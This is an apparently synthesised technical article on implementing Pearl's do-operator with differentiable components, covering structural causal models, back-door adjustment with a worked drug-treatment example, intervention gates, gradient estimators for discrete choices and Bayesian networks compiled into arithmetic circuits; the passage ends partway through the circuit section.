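# Implementing Pearl's do-operator with differentiable components

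## Bayesian networks, structural models and the do-operator

The do-operator is a notation and mathematical operation for describing what happens when something outside a system sets one of the system's variables. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed it in the 1990s as part of a theory of cause and effect. Ordinary conditional probability gives the chance of Y among the cases where X turned out to equal x, whereas the do-operator gives the chance of Y if someone makes X equal x. These probabilities can differ greatly. For example, a falling barometer is good evidence of a coming storm, but pushing the needle down by hand does not cause one.

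Researchers have since tried to build this operation into models that learn by gradient descent, the method used to train modern neural networks. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its parameters, usually arranged in layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of its inputs and passes the results through a simple nonlinear function. Training needs a loss, a single number that measures how badly the network's outputs fit the data. Gradient descent calculates how a small change in each parameter would change the loss, adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. Backpropagation makes this practical by applying the chain rule of calculus from the output back towards the input, which gives all the derivatives in a single backward pass. Both methods work on any computation made of steps that have derivatives, and a "differentiable component"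 is such a step or a block of them.

To build the do-operator from differentiable components, one must first define what it does, which requires both Bayesian networks and structural models.

### Bayesian networks and structural causal models

A Bayesian network has two parts. One is a graph whose nodes are variables and whose arrows never form a loop. The other is a set of conditional distributions, one per variable, which give the probability of each of its values for every combination of values of its parents, the variables with arrows pointing into it. Multiplying them together gives the probability of any complete assignment of values:

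P(v₁, …, vₙ) = P(v₁ | pa₁) × … × P(vₙ | paₙ)

Here paᵢ stands for the values of Vᵢ's parents. This product, the network's factorisation, saves space. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 joint states, but if none has more than three parents, ten tables with at most eight rows each hold the whole distribution.

Nothing so far makes the arrows causal. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, show this with two small models. In the first, X is a fair coin flip, Z copies X and Y copies Z, each with occasional errors. In the second, Y is the coin flip, Z copies Y and X copies Z. If every copying step has an error rate of, say, 10 per cent, the two models produce the same joint distribution, and in both, Y equals 1 in 82 per cent of the cases where X equals 1. But if X is forced to equal 1, the probability that Y equals 1 is still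 0.82 in the first model and 0.5 in the second, where Y comes before X. No amount of observational data could distinguish the two models, so a Bayesian network that fits the data could have its arrows in either direction.

A structural causal model, or SCM, supplies the missing direction. It has exogenous variables U, which stand for everything the model leaves unexplained, and a probability distribution P(U) over them. It has endogenous variables V, the ones it does explain. And for each endogenous variable it has a function

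vᵢ = fᵢ(paᵢ, uᵢ)

that computes the variable's value from its direct causes and from outside noise. These functions are the mechanisms. They are deterministic, so one draw of U settles every other value, and all the randomness in the model comes from P(U). An arrow from each input of a function to its output gives the causal graph.

If the exogenous variables are independent and each feeds only one mechanism, the SCM is called Markovian. Averaging over the exogenous variables then turns it into a Bayesian network whose arrows have a causal meaning. An exogenous variable that feeds two mechanisms is a hidden confounder, a common cause that makes its two effects correlated even when neither acts on the other.

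### Replacing a mechanism

Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, defines the operator in one step. Take an SCM M, delete the function that determines X, put the constant x in its place, and leave the other functions and P(U) alone. Call the result Mₓ. The interventional distribution is then just the ordinary distribution of Y in the new model:

P(y | do(x)) in M = P(y) in Mₓ

Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate the definition with two dice. Let X be their sum and Y their difference. Y is zero in one throw out of six. If we observe that the sum is two, Y must be zero, since both dice show a one. But suppose someone reports the sum as two whatever the dice show. This replaces the mechanism of X with the constant 2. The dice are unaffected, so the probability that Y is zero is still one in six.

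Economists were the first to represent an intervention by changing a model's equations. Bareinboim and colleagues trace the idea to Trygve Haavelmo's 1943 work and to Robert Strotz and Herman Wold, who in 1960 called it "wiping out" an equation. Pearl credits the link with graphs to a 1991 lecture in Uppsala, where Peter Spirtes showed a slide of how a causal diagram changes when someone manipulates a variable.

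That change is graph surgery, which deletes every arrow into X and keeps every arrow out of it. Surgery alone does not fully describe the operator. *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator* (2026) points out that the altered graph depends only on which variables someone sets, not on the values. In that paper's small model, A is pure noise, B is A plus more noise, and C is twice B. Both do(B=3) and do(B=5) delete the arrow from A to B and leave the same graph, but C is 6 under the first and 10 under the second. An implementation has to cut the arrow and also feed the new value forward.

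In a Markovian model the operator has an equally simple effect on the factorisation. Each factor P(vᵢ | paᵢ) describes one mechanism, so replacing the mechanism of X removes the factor for X and no other:

P(v | do(x)) = ∏ P(vᵢ | paᵢ), over every Vᵢ except X, with X = x throughout

Assignments in which X has any other value get probability zero. This formula is called the truncated factorisation. Conditioning on X=x instead keeps every factor in the product, discards the assignments where X has another value, and rescales the rest to sum to one. Because the factor for X stays in, conditioning on X=x changes the probabilities of the causes of X, whereas setting X=x does not.

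A randomised trial physically does much the same thing as the do-operator. A coin toss replaces the doctor's judgement, so the treatment no longer depends on anything that used to influence it.

The do-operator is distinct from the do-calculus. The operator changes a model, and someone who knows every mechanism can apply it, run the changed model and read off the answer without using the do-calculus. The do-calculus is for investigators who have only the causal graph and the observed distribution. Its three rules are used to rewrite an expression that contains do(x) as one that contains only observable probabilities. If such a rewriting exists, the effect is identifiable, which means that any two models with the same graph and the same observed distribution give the same effect.

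### Three levels of question

Pearl sorts questions about a system into three levels. Questions of association, such as how likely a disease is given a symptom, have the form P(y | x). Questions of intervention, such as whether my headache will go away if I take an aspirin, have the form P(y | do(x)). Counterfactual questions are about a case whose outcome is already known. For example, if I took an aspirin and my headache went away, would it have gone away without the aspirin?

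Each level requires more of the model than the one below it. A well-fitted joint distribution is enough to answer questions about association. According to *3 layer causal hierarchy*, a short note from Pearl's department, randomised trials or a causal Bayesian network can answer interventional questions, but counterfactual questions require the structural equations, or at least some of their properties. This is because a counterfactual combines what happened to one individual with what would have happened to the same individual in an altered model, and conditional probabilities do not track individuals. Bareinboim and colleagues proved that data from one level are almost never enough to answer every question at the next.

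### A treatment that looks helpful

Bareinboim and colleagues supply a medical example that Darwiche (2022), in *Causal Inference Using Tractable Circuits*, takes over and tabulates in full. It is small enough to check by hand. Three yes-or-no variables are open to observation: X is treatment with a drug, Y is survival and Z is hypertension. A hidden variable U_r stands for natural resistance to the disease, which a quarter of the population has. Three further noise variables U_z, U_x and U_y equal 1 with probability 0.95, 0.9 and 0.7. The mechanisms are these:

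- Z = 1 exactly when U_r = 1 and U_z = 1. So 95 per cent of resistant people have hypertension, and nobody else does.
- X = Z when U_x = 1, and the opposite of Z otherwise. Doctors give the drug to 90 per cent of patients with hypertension and 10 per cent of those without.
- With the drug, Y = 1 exactly when U_r = 1. Without it, Y = 1 when U_y and U_r are equal, so 70 per cent of resistant people survive and 30 per cent of the others.

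The causal graph therefore has the chain Z → X → Y, plus arrows from U_r to both Z and Y.

The four exogenous variables have sixteen joint settings, which Darwiche calls worlds. The paper's table gives each world's probability and the resulting values of Z, X and Y. The worlds with X = 1 have a total probability of 0.290, and those that also have Y = 1 total 0.215, so P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.215 / 0.290 = 0.741. For untreated patients, P(Y=1 | X=0) = 0.227 / 0.710 = 0.320. On these figures, the drug seems to raise survival by 42 percentage points.

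The intervention do(X=1) replaces the treatment mechanism with the constant 1. Survival then depends only on U_r, and P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 0.25. Under do(X=0), resistant people contribute 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.175 and the rest contribute 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.225, so P(Y=1 | do(X=0)) = 0.40. Giving everyone the drug therefore lowers survival by 15 percentage points compared with giving it to no one.

The reversal occurs because doctors prescribe the drug on the basis of hypertension, which only resistant people have. As a result, 74 per cent of treated patients are resistant, compared with 5 per cent of untreated patients. Treated patients do well because most of them were resistant before treatment.

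"Harmful" here means harmful as a policy for the whole population. Among people with hypertension, the drug raises survival from 0.7 to 1, so doctors who mostly reserve it for them are choosing well. Bareinboim and colleagues also use the example to illustrate the third level, finding that only about 2 per cent of the patients who went untreated and died would have lived if they had taken the drug.

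### Back-door adjustment

The figures of 0.25 and 0.40 came from the mechanisms, hidden resistance included. An investigator who has only the graph and records of X, Y and Z can still get them. Start from the truncated factorisation, with U_r as one of the nodes, and drop the factor P(x | z). Writing u for the value of U_r:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z Σ_u P(u) P(z | u) P(y | x, u)

Since P(u) P(z | u) equals P(z) P(u | z), this is the same as

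P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z) Σ_u P(u | z) P(y | x, u)

Two independences in the graph do the rest. Resistance affects treatment only through hypertension, so once z is known x adds no information about u, and P(u | z) = P(u | x, z). Hypertension affects survival only through treatment, so once x and u are known z adds nothing, and P(y | x, u) = P(y | x, z, u). Put both into the inner sum and it becomes the ordinary expansion of P(y | x, z). The hidden variable has dropped out:

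P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

This method, back-door adjustment, takes the survival rate within each hypertension group and averages the rates, weighting each group by its share of the whole population. The following figures come from Darwiche's sixteen worlds.

| | Share of everyone | Share of the treated | Share of the untreated | Survival among the treated | Survival among the untreated |
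|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | 0.2375 | 0.737 | 0.033 | 1.0000 | 0.7000 |
| No hypertension | 0.7625 | 0.263 | 0.967 | 0.0164 | 0.3066 |

For do(X=1) the formula gives 0.2375 × 1 + 0.7625 × 0.0164 = 0.25. For do(X=0) it gives 0.2375 × 0.7 + 0.7625 × 0.3066 = 0.40. Both match the answers from the mechanisms. Weighting the same survival rates by the shares among the treated and the untreated instead gives 0.741 and 0.320 again. In this example, the observational and interventional results differ only because the former use the weights P(z | x) and the latter use P(z).

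The formula is valid for any set of variables Z that contains no descendant of X and blocks every path between X and Y that begins with an arrow into X. These are called back-door paths, and through them X and Y can be correlated without X acting on Y. The treatment example has one, X ← Z ← U_r → Y, and holding Z fixed blocks it. If nobody had recorded hypertension, data on X and Y alone would not determine the effect. Adjusting for every available variable is not safe either, because holding a variable fixed opens a path where two arrows meet head to head at that variable.

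So the graph determines the formula, whose terms are then estimated from the data. *"The Book of Why" by Pearl and Mackenzie* (2019), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, strongly endorses this split between qualitative arrows and quantitative estimation, but doubts that the do-operator makes sense "as a general construct".

### Variables nobody can set

The treatment example already contains one source of such doubt. The model gives a value for P(y | do(Z=1)) as readily as for any other intervention, but no clinical procedure corresponds to do(Z=1), because nobody can administer hypertension the way a doctor gives a drug.

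The best-known version of the objection is about obesity. The epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and S. L. Taubman argued that studies of obesity and mortality fail to specify which intervention on body mass index they are comparing. Diet, exercise and surgery might bring the same person to the same index but leave that person with different chances of dying. As Pearl (2018) restates the argument in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, P(death | do(obesity=x)) would then have many values for a single x and so would not be a function. Other epidemiologists reject this view. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* objects that it would also rule out hypertension, high cholesterol and the BRCA gene variants as causes, and leave the field with nothing to study except interventions.

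Pearl answers that do(x) has always referred to an ideal, minimal change that sets X and changes nothing else directly, not to particular interventions such as diets or operations. In that sense it is "manipulation-neutral". Similarly, one can change the pressure in a tyre only by changing the volume, the temperature or the amount of gas, but nobody concludes from this that pressure has no effect of its own on how bumpy the ride is.

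A definition inside a model might still convey nothing about the world, and Pearl (2019), in *On the Interpretation of do(x)*, takes up that worry directly. Suppose a diet I affects life expectancy Y only by way of cholesterol X, with no hidden confounding. Then

E(Y | do(I)) = Σ_x P(x | do(I)) E(Y | do(x))

The last factor is the effect of cholesterol, which nobody can set directly, but it constrains the effect of diet, which people can set. If the factor is the same for every x, no diet that works only through cholesterol will lengthen anyone's life. It also limits what any future treatment could achieve through cholesterol, which is useful to know before paying to develop one. Even someone who thinks do(x) has no empirical meaning can use it as a step in a derivation, as engineers use complex numbers. Pearl's example is the tar in smokers' lungs. A standard proof uses do(tar) to derive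 the effect of smoking, but do(tar) does not appear in the final formula.

Pearl proposes indirect tests of the assumptions on which the value of do(x) rests. If the graph permits several adjustment sets, they must all give the same answer. If a variable upstream of X can be manipulated, one can randomise it and compare the result with the model's prediction from observational data. A mismatch refutes the assumptions.

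This answers the objection that do(x) is meaningless when X cannot be manipulated directly. It is a weaker answer to Hernán and Taubman's own objection, because the cholesterol argument assumes that the diet affects Y only through X, and they doubt that two routes to the same body mass index leave a body in the same condition. Pearl partly concedes the point in the 2018 paper, where he says that the index is a coarse proxy and that obesity would ideally be a vector of many factors. The disagreement is then about whether a modeller's variable is detailed enough that how it got its value no longer matters. Evidence can bear on this question, and Zoh, Yu and colleagues (2023) observe in *Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* that although nobody can randomise people to obesity itself, similar results from several different methods of weight loss would support an effect of obesity.

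Researchers still disagree about whether a cause must be manipulable. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) describes both schools and adopts the view that it must, because the paper aims to find things people can fix. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) raises a wider problem, which applies to drugs as much as to obesity: how to decide which real actions count as which interventions in a model. Counting an action as do(x) whenever its results match the model's prediction for do(x) is circular, and would make the model impossible to refute. The paper sets out five requirements for an interpretation, including that a single action should not count as two interventions with different predicted results, and proves that no non-circular interpretation satisfies them all. The problem does not arise for variables inside a computer program, which a programmer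 can overwrite at will, unless they are meant to represent something outside the program.

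## What a differentiable intervention requires

An intervention on X replaces the mechanism that computes X from its causes with a constant x. This replacement can't be made in small steps. Gradient descent works only on quantities that can change gradually, so a differentiable do-operator needs a derivative with respect to something other than the replacement. The four candidates are the parameters of the mechanisms that the intervention leaves alone, the value x, the choice of which variables to set, and the causal graph.

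### Derivatives in the edited model

The parameters and the value x are the easy cases, because the edit comes first and the derivative afterwards. Javaloy, Sánchez-Martín and Valera (2023), in *Causal normalizing flows*, use a small chain as an illustration:

x₁ = u₁

x₂ = 2x₁ + u₂

x₃ = 3x₂ + u₃

Without intervention, the chain gives x₃ = 6u₁ + 3u₂ + u₃, so raising u₁ by 1 raises x₃ by 6. The intervention do(x₂=a) replaces the equation for x₂ with x₂ = a, which gives x₃ = 3a + u₃. The derivative of x₃ is then 3 with respect to a and 0 with respect to u₁, because u₁ affected x₃ only through the replaced equation. The edited chain is still an ordinary program, and standard backpropagation computes both derivatives.

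Suppose the 3 is a learnable weight w. After the intervention, x₃ = wa + u₃, and its derivative with respect to w is a. Its derivative with respect to any weight in the deleted equation is 0. Training on experimental data depends on that zero, because when experimenters set x₂ themselves, the results contain no information about how x₂ is normally determined and should not change that part of the model. In the treatment example, data from a randomised trial could improve a model of survival but should not change a model of how doctors prescribe.

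The derivative with respect to *a* helps find the best dose or temperature to set, if intermediate values make sense. For a treatment that a patient either gets or doesn't, only the difference between the two interventions is meaningful, which is −0.15 in the treatment example.

Differentiating with respect to the graph is a separate problem, in which the investigator does not know which arrows exist and uses data to fit a weight or probability for each possible arrow. The remaining case, differentiating with respect to the choice of which variables to set, takes more work and is easier to follow once three similar ideas have been distinguished from it.

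### Conditioning, stop-gradient and partial derivatives

Code can produce the right derivative, or the right average, without performing an intervention. For example, it might condition on x₂=a instead. Suppose the three noise terms are independent normal draws with mean 0 and variance 1. Among the runs in which x₂ happens to equal a, the average of x₁ is 0.4a, whereas after do(x₂=a) it is still 0. The average of x₃ is 3a in both cases because nothing confounds x₂ and x₃, so a programmer who checks only x₃ will not notice the error.

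Stop-gradient is a function in machine-learning libraries (called "detach" in PyTorch) that returns its input unchanged but has a reported derivative of zero. Ścibior and Wood (2021) point out in *Differentiable Particle Filtering without Modifying the Forward Pass* that no real function has both properties, so they reason about it with special rules. If stop-gradient is applied to x₂ where it enters the equation for x₃, backpropagation gives a derivative of 0 with respect to u₁, as it would after an intervention, but x₃ still depends on u₁. With the other noise terms at zero, x₃ is 6 when u₁ is 1 and 12 when u₁ is 2. The intervention do(x₂=5) removes this dependence, so x₃ is 15 in both cases.

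A partial derivative describes one equation with its other inputs held fixed. Since x₁ does not appear in the equation for x₃, the partial derivative there is 0. But do(x₁=a) gives x₃ = 6a + 3u₂ + u₃, whose derivative with respect to a is 6, because changing x₁ changes x₂, which changes x₃. The derivative after an intervention sums the effects along every directed path from the intervened variable to the outcome.

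### A gate on the mechanism

To make the choice of variables differentiable, give X a gate m between 0 and 1 and let it mix two mechanisms, X's own and a point mass at the value x* that the intervention would impose:

P_m(x | pa) = (1 − m) P(x | pa) + m [x = x*]

The square bracket equals 1 when x is x* and 0 otherwise. At m = 0 the mechanism is unchanged, and at m = 1 it is that of do(X=x*). *Identifying Causal Effects via Context-specific Independence Relations* (2020) represents these two cases by adding a node I_X to the graph. X follows its parents when I_X is 0 and takes its value independently of them when I_X is 1. The gate m is the probability that I_X equals 1. For example, a clinic could implement m = 0.3 by tossing a coin for each patient that lands heads 30 per cent of the time, always treating on heads and leaving the decision to the doctor on tails.

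In the treatment example, 44.2 per cent of patients survive under the doctors' own practice and 25 per cent survive if everyone gets the drug. With the gate at m,

P_m(Y=1) = (1 − m) × 0.442 + m × 0.25 = 0.442 − 0.192m

The result is a straight line because m appears linearly in one factor of the factorisation and in no other. A gate towards withholding the drug gives 0.442 − 0.042m. Both lines slope down, so gradient ascent on survival would leave both gates at 0, which is correct because the doctors already prescribe well.

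A gate strictly between 0 and 1 is one kind of soft intervention. *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2026) uses Correa and Bareinboim's general definition, in which a soft intervention replaces one mechanism with another that may still depend on the variable's causes. The new mechanism might set a dose according to the patient's age or draw it from a chosen distribution. *Jointly interventional and observational data* (2013) considers the case where the value is drawn independently of everything else in the system. In 2019, Edward Kennedy proposed the incremental intervention, which multiplies each person's odds of treatment by a constant. In the treatment example, doubling the odds raises the treatment rate from 90 to 95 per cent among patients with hypertension and from 10 to 18 per cent among the rest, and survival falls from 0.442 to 0.427.

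Simulations also use gates under other names. *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (Quera-Bofarull, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) describes an epidemic model in which each infected person obeys a quarantine rule with a given probability, and the modellers want the derivative of the epidemic's course with respect to that probability.

### Several gates at once

With two gates and an independent coin for each, the expected outcome is a weighted average of four cases. Write E₁₀ for the expected outcome when someone sets only the first variable, and so on:

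E(m₁, m₂) = (1−m₁)(1−m₂) E₀₀ + m₁(1−m₂) E₁₀ + (1−m₁)m₂ E₀₁ + m₁m₂ E₁₁

This expression is multilinear, meaning that it is linear in each gate when the other is fixed, but it also contains a product term, m₁m₂. The coefficient of that term, E₁₁ − E₁₀ − E₀₁ + E₀₀, measures the interaction between the interventions. The gradient at m = 0 contains only the single effects, E₁₀ − E₀₀ and E₀₁ − E₀₀.

Interventions interact even in the linear chain. Suppose gate m₁ sets x₁ to 1 and gate m₂ sets x₂ to 1. The mean of x₃ is 0 with no intervention, 6 with only the first and 3 with only the second. Adding the single effects predicts 9 for both together, but the mean is 3, because x₁ no longer affects x₃ once x₂ is set. For any gate values, the mean is E = 6m₁ + 3m₂ − 6m₁m₂. The product term vanishes if the outcome is a sum of separate contributions and none of the set variables affects another. *Learning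 Joint Interventional Effects from Single-Variable Interventions in Additive Models* (2025) relies on additivity to predict joint interventions from experiments on one variable at a time.

A worse case is a safe that opens only when two keys turn, neither of which normally does. The probability that it opens is m₁m₂, and at (0, 0) both derivatives are zero, so gradient ascent stays there. Starting from (0.5, 0.5) solves that. But with a penalty of 0.1 for turning each key, the objective becomes m₁m₂ − 0.1m₁ − 0.1m₂, and turning neither key is a local maximum with a score of 0, although turning both scores 0.8.

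The outcome always reaches its maximum at some corner, where every gate is 0 or 1. With all the other gates fixed, the outcome is linear in any one gate, so moving that gate to one of its two ends cannot lower the outcome. Repeating this for each gate turns any fractional solution into a corner that is at least as good. This argument does not identify the best corner, though, and the number of corners doubles with every variable. *Near-Optimal Multi-Perturbation Experimental Design for Causal Structure Learning* (2021) cites a proof that a related search, for the experiments that identify a causal graph while disturbing the fewest variables, is NP-hard.

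The alternative is to treat the choice as discrete throughout. *Causal Bayesian Optimization* (2026) reviews an approach that uses the graph to shortlist sets of variables that might be optimal and predicts the outcomes for each set with a statistical model. This avoids the flat spots and local maxima of gates but requires a separate model for each set.

### Mixing values instead of mechanisms

A tempting shortcut is to blend the numbers:

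x̃ = (1 − m) × (X's own value) + m × x*

Quera-Bofarull and colleagues use this construction to differentiate through if-else statements in general. The program evaluates both branches and returns their weighted average. In the linear chain, this blending gives the same average for x₃ as the gate does, but in other models it may not. Suppose X's own value is −1, the intervention would set it to 1, and Y = X². A gate always makes X either −1 or 1, so Y is 1 whatever m is. Blending with m = 0.5 makes X equal to 0, so Y is 0.

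For a continuous variable, blending can serve as a soft intervention that moves everybody part of the way towards x*. This doesn't work for the yes-or-no treatment, because the model defines survival only for X = 0 and X = 1. If the doctor withholds the drug and m is 0.5, the survival mechanism receives X = 0.5. A neural network in its place would return a number, but no training case would have constrained that number. The gate avoids this problem by mixing outcomes that were each computed from a permitted input.

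### Gradients through discrete variables

The gate's derivative is exact if the program can sum over all the cases, as arithmetic circuits do for Bayesian networks. Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016), in *The Concrete Distribution*, say that exact summation is always the better choice where feasible. A large model has too many cases to sum, so the program has to sample a binary value for the gate and run the simulation on the result, but this sampling step has no useful derivative.

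Arya, Schauer and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Differentiation of Programs with Discrete Randomness*, explain why standard differentiation gives the wrong derivative for a coin toss. A program can simulate a toss that gives 1 with probability p by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and returning 1 if the number is at least 1 − p, and 0 otherwise. The average result is p, so its derivative with respect to p is 1. But for almost any draw, a tiny change in p leaves the result unchanged, so standard differentiation, which works on one draw at a time, returns 0.

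Standard differentiation can also give a misleading gradient instead of a zero one. *ADEV* (Lew, Huot and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a coin lands heads with probability θ, and the loss is 0 for heads and −θ/2 for tails. The expected loss is (θ² − θ)/2, which is lowest at θ = 0.5. As θ rises, the reward for tails grows but tails becomes less likely, and standard differentiation accounts only for the first change. Its gradient is negative for every θ between 0 and 1, so an optimiser that follows it goes well past 0.5.

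Researchers have several ways around this, each with drawbacks. An estimate is biased if it is wrong on average, and it has high variance if it changes a lot from one sample to the next.

The Gumbel-max trick turns a random choice into a deterministic function of the options' probabilities and independent noise. For options with probabilities α₁, α₂ and so on, it draws a uniform random number U for each option, computes the noise term G = −log(−log U), and takes the option with the largest log α + G. This picks each option with exactly its own probability. The adjustable probabilities enter through the sum log α + G, which has a derivative. Taking the largest still gives no useful gradient, because its derivative is 0 except at ties, where it is undefined.

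Maddison and colleagues therefore replace the "largest" step with a softmax, a smooth function that turns scores into positive fractions adding up to 1. A temperature λ controls its sharpness:

X_k = exp((log α_k + G_k)/λ) / Σ_i exp((log α_i + G_i)/λ)

Take two options with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 and noise terms of 0.2 and 1.5. The hard choice is the first option, or (1, 0). The softmax gives about (0.71, 0.29) at λ = 1 and (0.9999, 0.0001) at λ = 0.1. Gradients can now pass through the choice, usually with low variance, but they are biased because they are gradients of a slightly different model. Lowering the temperature λ reduces the bias and raises the variance. The later mechanisms also receive these fractions as inputs, so a patient can again be half-treated. *Unbiased Single-Queried Gradient for Combinatorial Objective* (2026) deals with problems where fractional inputs rule the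 method out because the objective is meaningful only for discrete choices.

Straight-through estimators keep the discrete choice in the forward pass and use the smooth version only for the derivative. A programmer can do this with stop-gradient, by computing

hard choice + soft choice − stop-gradient(soft choice)

The soft terms cancel in value, and the derivative comes entirely from the middle term. The forward simulation stays exact, which *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026) gives as its reason for using the method. The paper also argues that optimisation can work with biased gradients if they point in a useful direction, and reports that its gradients did so in its applications.

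Let B be the gate's random value, equal to 1 with probability m and 0 otherwise, and let f(B) be everything the model computes from it. The true derivative of the average of f(B) with respect to m is f(1) − f(0). The basic straight-through estimate instead uses the slope of f at the sampled value of B. Wang and Bui (2026), in *Beyond ReinMax*, set out the known result that this estimate is correct on average only to first order, so it is exact when f is a straight line. The functions B, B² and B − sin(2πB) all equal 0 at B = 0 and 1 at B = 1, so each has a true derivative of 1. The straight-through estimate averages 1 for the first, 2m for the second and about −5.3 for the third, which has the wrong sign. A network trained only on zeros and ones could have any of these shapes, because discrete data don't determine the slopes at 0 and 1 that the estimate depends on.

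ReinMax, a refinement that Wang and Bui build on, averages the slopes at B = 0 and B = 1. This gives the correct gradient for B² but leaves the error for B − sin(2πB) unchanged. ReinMax's gradient is also noisier than the straight-through gradient, with a standard deviation of 7.4 compared with 2.7 when Wang and Bui measured both in a network with a small discrete layer. They propose variants that reduce this noise.

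Score-function estimators, also known as REINFORCE, do not use the slope of f. They multiply the outcome by the derivative of the log-probability of the choice that produced it. For the gate, the estimate is f(1)/m when the coin gives 1 and −f(0)/(1−m) when it gives 0, so its expected value is exactly f(1) − f(0). The method is unbiased and works with any f, but its variance can be very large. If f(0) = 100, f(1) = 101 and m = 0.5, the estimates are 202 and −200, and the program has to average many thousands of them to get close to the true value of 1. Subtracting a baseline from the outcomes can reduce the variance. In this example, a baseline of 100.5 makes every estimate exactly 1, though baselines in practice are rarely that good.

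Arya and colleagues offer an unbiased alternative that follows both the original run and a second run in which one discrete choice has flipped, with a weight for how quickly the chance of a flip grows with p. For a count of successes in n trials, the variance of their estimate grows in proportion to n, compared with n³ for the score function. The method suits interventions because both runs use only permitted values. However, the exact version works forwards from each input, which is slow for models with many parameters. The backward version requires a smoothing step, and one form of it is the straight-through estimator. No method is best everywhere, and the library *Storchastic* (van Krieken, Tomczak and ten Teije, 2021) lets the programmer choose a different estimator for each random step.

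### Choosing experiments by gradient

Experimental design is the clearest use of a differentiable choice of interventions. In *Differentiable Multi-Target Causal Bayesian Experimental Design*, Annadani, Tigas and colleagues (2023) choose which variables to set, and to what values, to learn the most about an unknown causal graph. Their method optimizes a score for each possible target and a value for each variable. It samples targets with the Gumbel-softmax, or with a version for independent binary choices if an experiment may set several variables, and sends gradients back with the straight-through estimator. The values are continuous, so they need only ordinary gradient ascent.

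The objective is the expected information gain, the amount by which an experiment's result should reduce uncertainty about the causal model. To estimate it, the method draws a candidate model, simulates the experiment in it, and compares the probability of the simulated result under that model with its average probability under other candidates. An experiment scores well if the candidates predict different results. These probabilities come from the truncated factorisation.

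In a simulated test with 40 variables, each method chose two experiments that set five variables apiece. The graphs inferred with the new method differed from the true one by 0.44 edges on average, compared with 15.59 for an earlier greedy method and 43.78 for random choice. The gap is less decisive than it looks because the standard errors for the two rivals were larger than their averages, which suggests that a few very bad runs account for much of the difference. The methods were much closer on the F1 score, which measures how accurately a method recovers edges on a scale from 0 to 1. The new method scored 0.99, the greedy method 0.97 and random choice 0.91. The rivals also had to set every target to the value 5, whereas the new method chose its values, so the test does not show how much of the gain came from choosing better targets. The experimenters also added some graphs to the candidate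 set because those graphs fit observational data as well as the true graph does.

Gradients can help choose an intervention target even when the method does not differentiate through the choice. *Trust Your ∇* (2022) scores each possible target by the size of the gradient that an intervention there would produce in the graph-learning model, and favours targets with high scores. The same tools also apply when an experiment has already happened and nobody is sure which variables it changed. *MetaCaDI* (2025) treats the unknown targets as a list of zeros and ones, relaxes the list with the Gumbel-softmax, and learns it by comparing predicted values with and without the intervention. For a similar extension, *PACER* (2026) considers either the score function, which would add variance, or a straight-through estimator, which would add bias.

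### Five requirements

A model that implements the do-operator with differentiable components has to meet five requirements.

1. Its mechanisms must be separable. Someone could rewrite the chain as x₁ = u₁, x₂ = 2u₁ + u₂ and x₃ = 6u₁ + 3u₂ + u₃, which produces the same data. But replacing the formula for x₂ with a constant would then leave x₃ unchanged, because x₂ no longer appears in it. Javaloy and colleagues get round this by changing the noise instead of the equations. Choosing u₂ = a − 2u₁ makes x₂ equal to a and x₃ equal to 3a + u₃, as it should be. That still requires the model to have a separate noise source for each variable.

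2. The forward computation must be that of do(X=x), whatever happens in the backward pass. *Causality-Encoded Diffusion Models for Interventional Sampling and Edge Inference* (2026) describes the result in a form that a programmer can check: after an intervention, the ancestors of the variable keep the distributions they had before, while its descendants may change.

3. The gradients must be usable. They should be zero for the mechanism that the intervention replaced, and for the remaining quantities they should have the right sign and little enough noise to learn from. For discrete variables, a comparison with f(1) − f(0) on a few cases would expose a straight-through estimate that points the wrong way.

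4. Several interventions must combine correctly. Interventions on different variables replace different equations, so their order should not matter. In an implementation that changes the noise, it can. Suppose u₁ = 1 and a programmer sets x₂ to 5 by choosing u₂ = 3. If the programmer then sets x₁ to 4, x₂ becomes 11. The program has to work out u₂ again after every change upstream.

5. There must be grounds for trusting the answer. One is that the effect is identifiable. Another is that the data cover the intervention. *Calibrated Bayesian Inference for Stochastic Intervention Effects* (2026) states this condition, positivity, as a rule that an intervention may give a treatment only to kinds of people who sometimes receive it already. If doctors never gave the drug to patients without hypertension, do(X=1) would treat 76 per cent of the population on the basis of no relevant records, and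 a neural network would still return a survival rate and a gradient. Kennedy's incremental interventions satisfy the rule automatically, because doubling odds of zero leaves them at zero. Javaloy and colleagues' method has a similar limit, since it can set a variable only to values that are possible in the original model. Optimisation makes the danger greater: gradient ascent on x moves towards whatever values the model rates most highly, including values that it rates highly only because no data ever corrected it.

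## Interventions in a Bayesian network compiled into a circuit

A Bayesian network over discrete variables stores each mechanism in its own table, so a program can replace one mechanism without changing the others. Compiling the network into an arithmetic circuit, a graph of additions and multiplications, makes the whole model differentiable. The circuit sums over every case exactly, so it doesn't need the biased or noisy gradient estimators that sampling requires.

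### The network polynomial

The circuit computes a polynomial with two kinds of input. A parameter θ is one entry in one of the network's tables, such as θ(X=1 | Z=0), the probability of treatment without hypertension. An indicator λ belongs to one value of one variable. It is 1 if the question allows that value and 0 if the question rules it out. The network polynomial has one term for each complete assignment of values, and each term is the product of that assignment's parameters and indicators:

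f(θ, λ) = Σ_v ∏ᵢ θ(vᵢ | paᵢ) λ(vᵢ)

This idea comes from Darwiche (2013), in *A Differential Approach to Inference in Bayesian Networks*, whose journal version dates from 2003. For the treatment example, averaging over the noise in Z, X and Y leaves a network of four yes-or-no variables: resistance U_r, hypertension Z, treatment X and survival Y. Its tables have 18 parameters. The three observable variables have two indicators each, and the polynomial has 16 terms:

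f = Σ θ(u) θ(z | u) θ(x | z) θ(y | x, u) λ(z) λ(x) λ(y)

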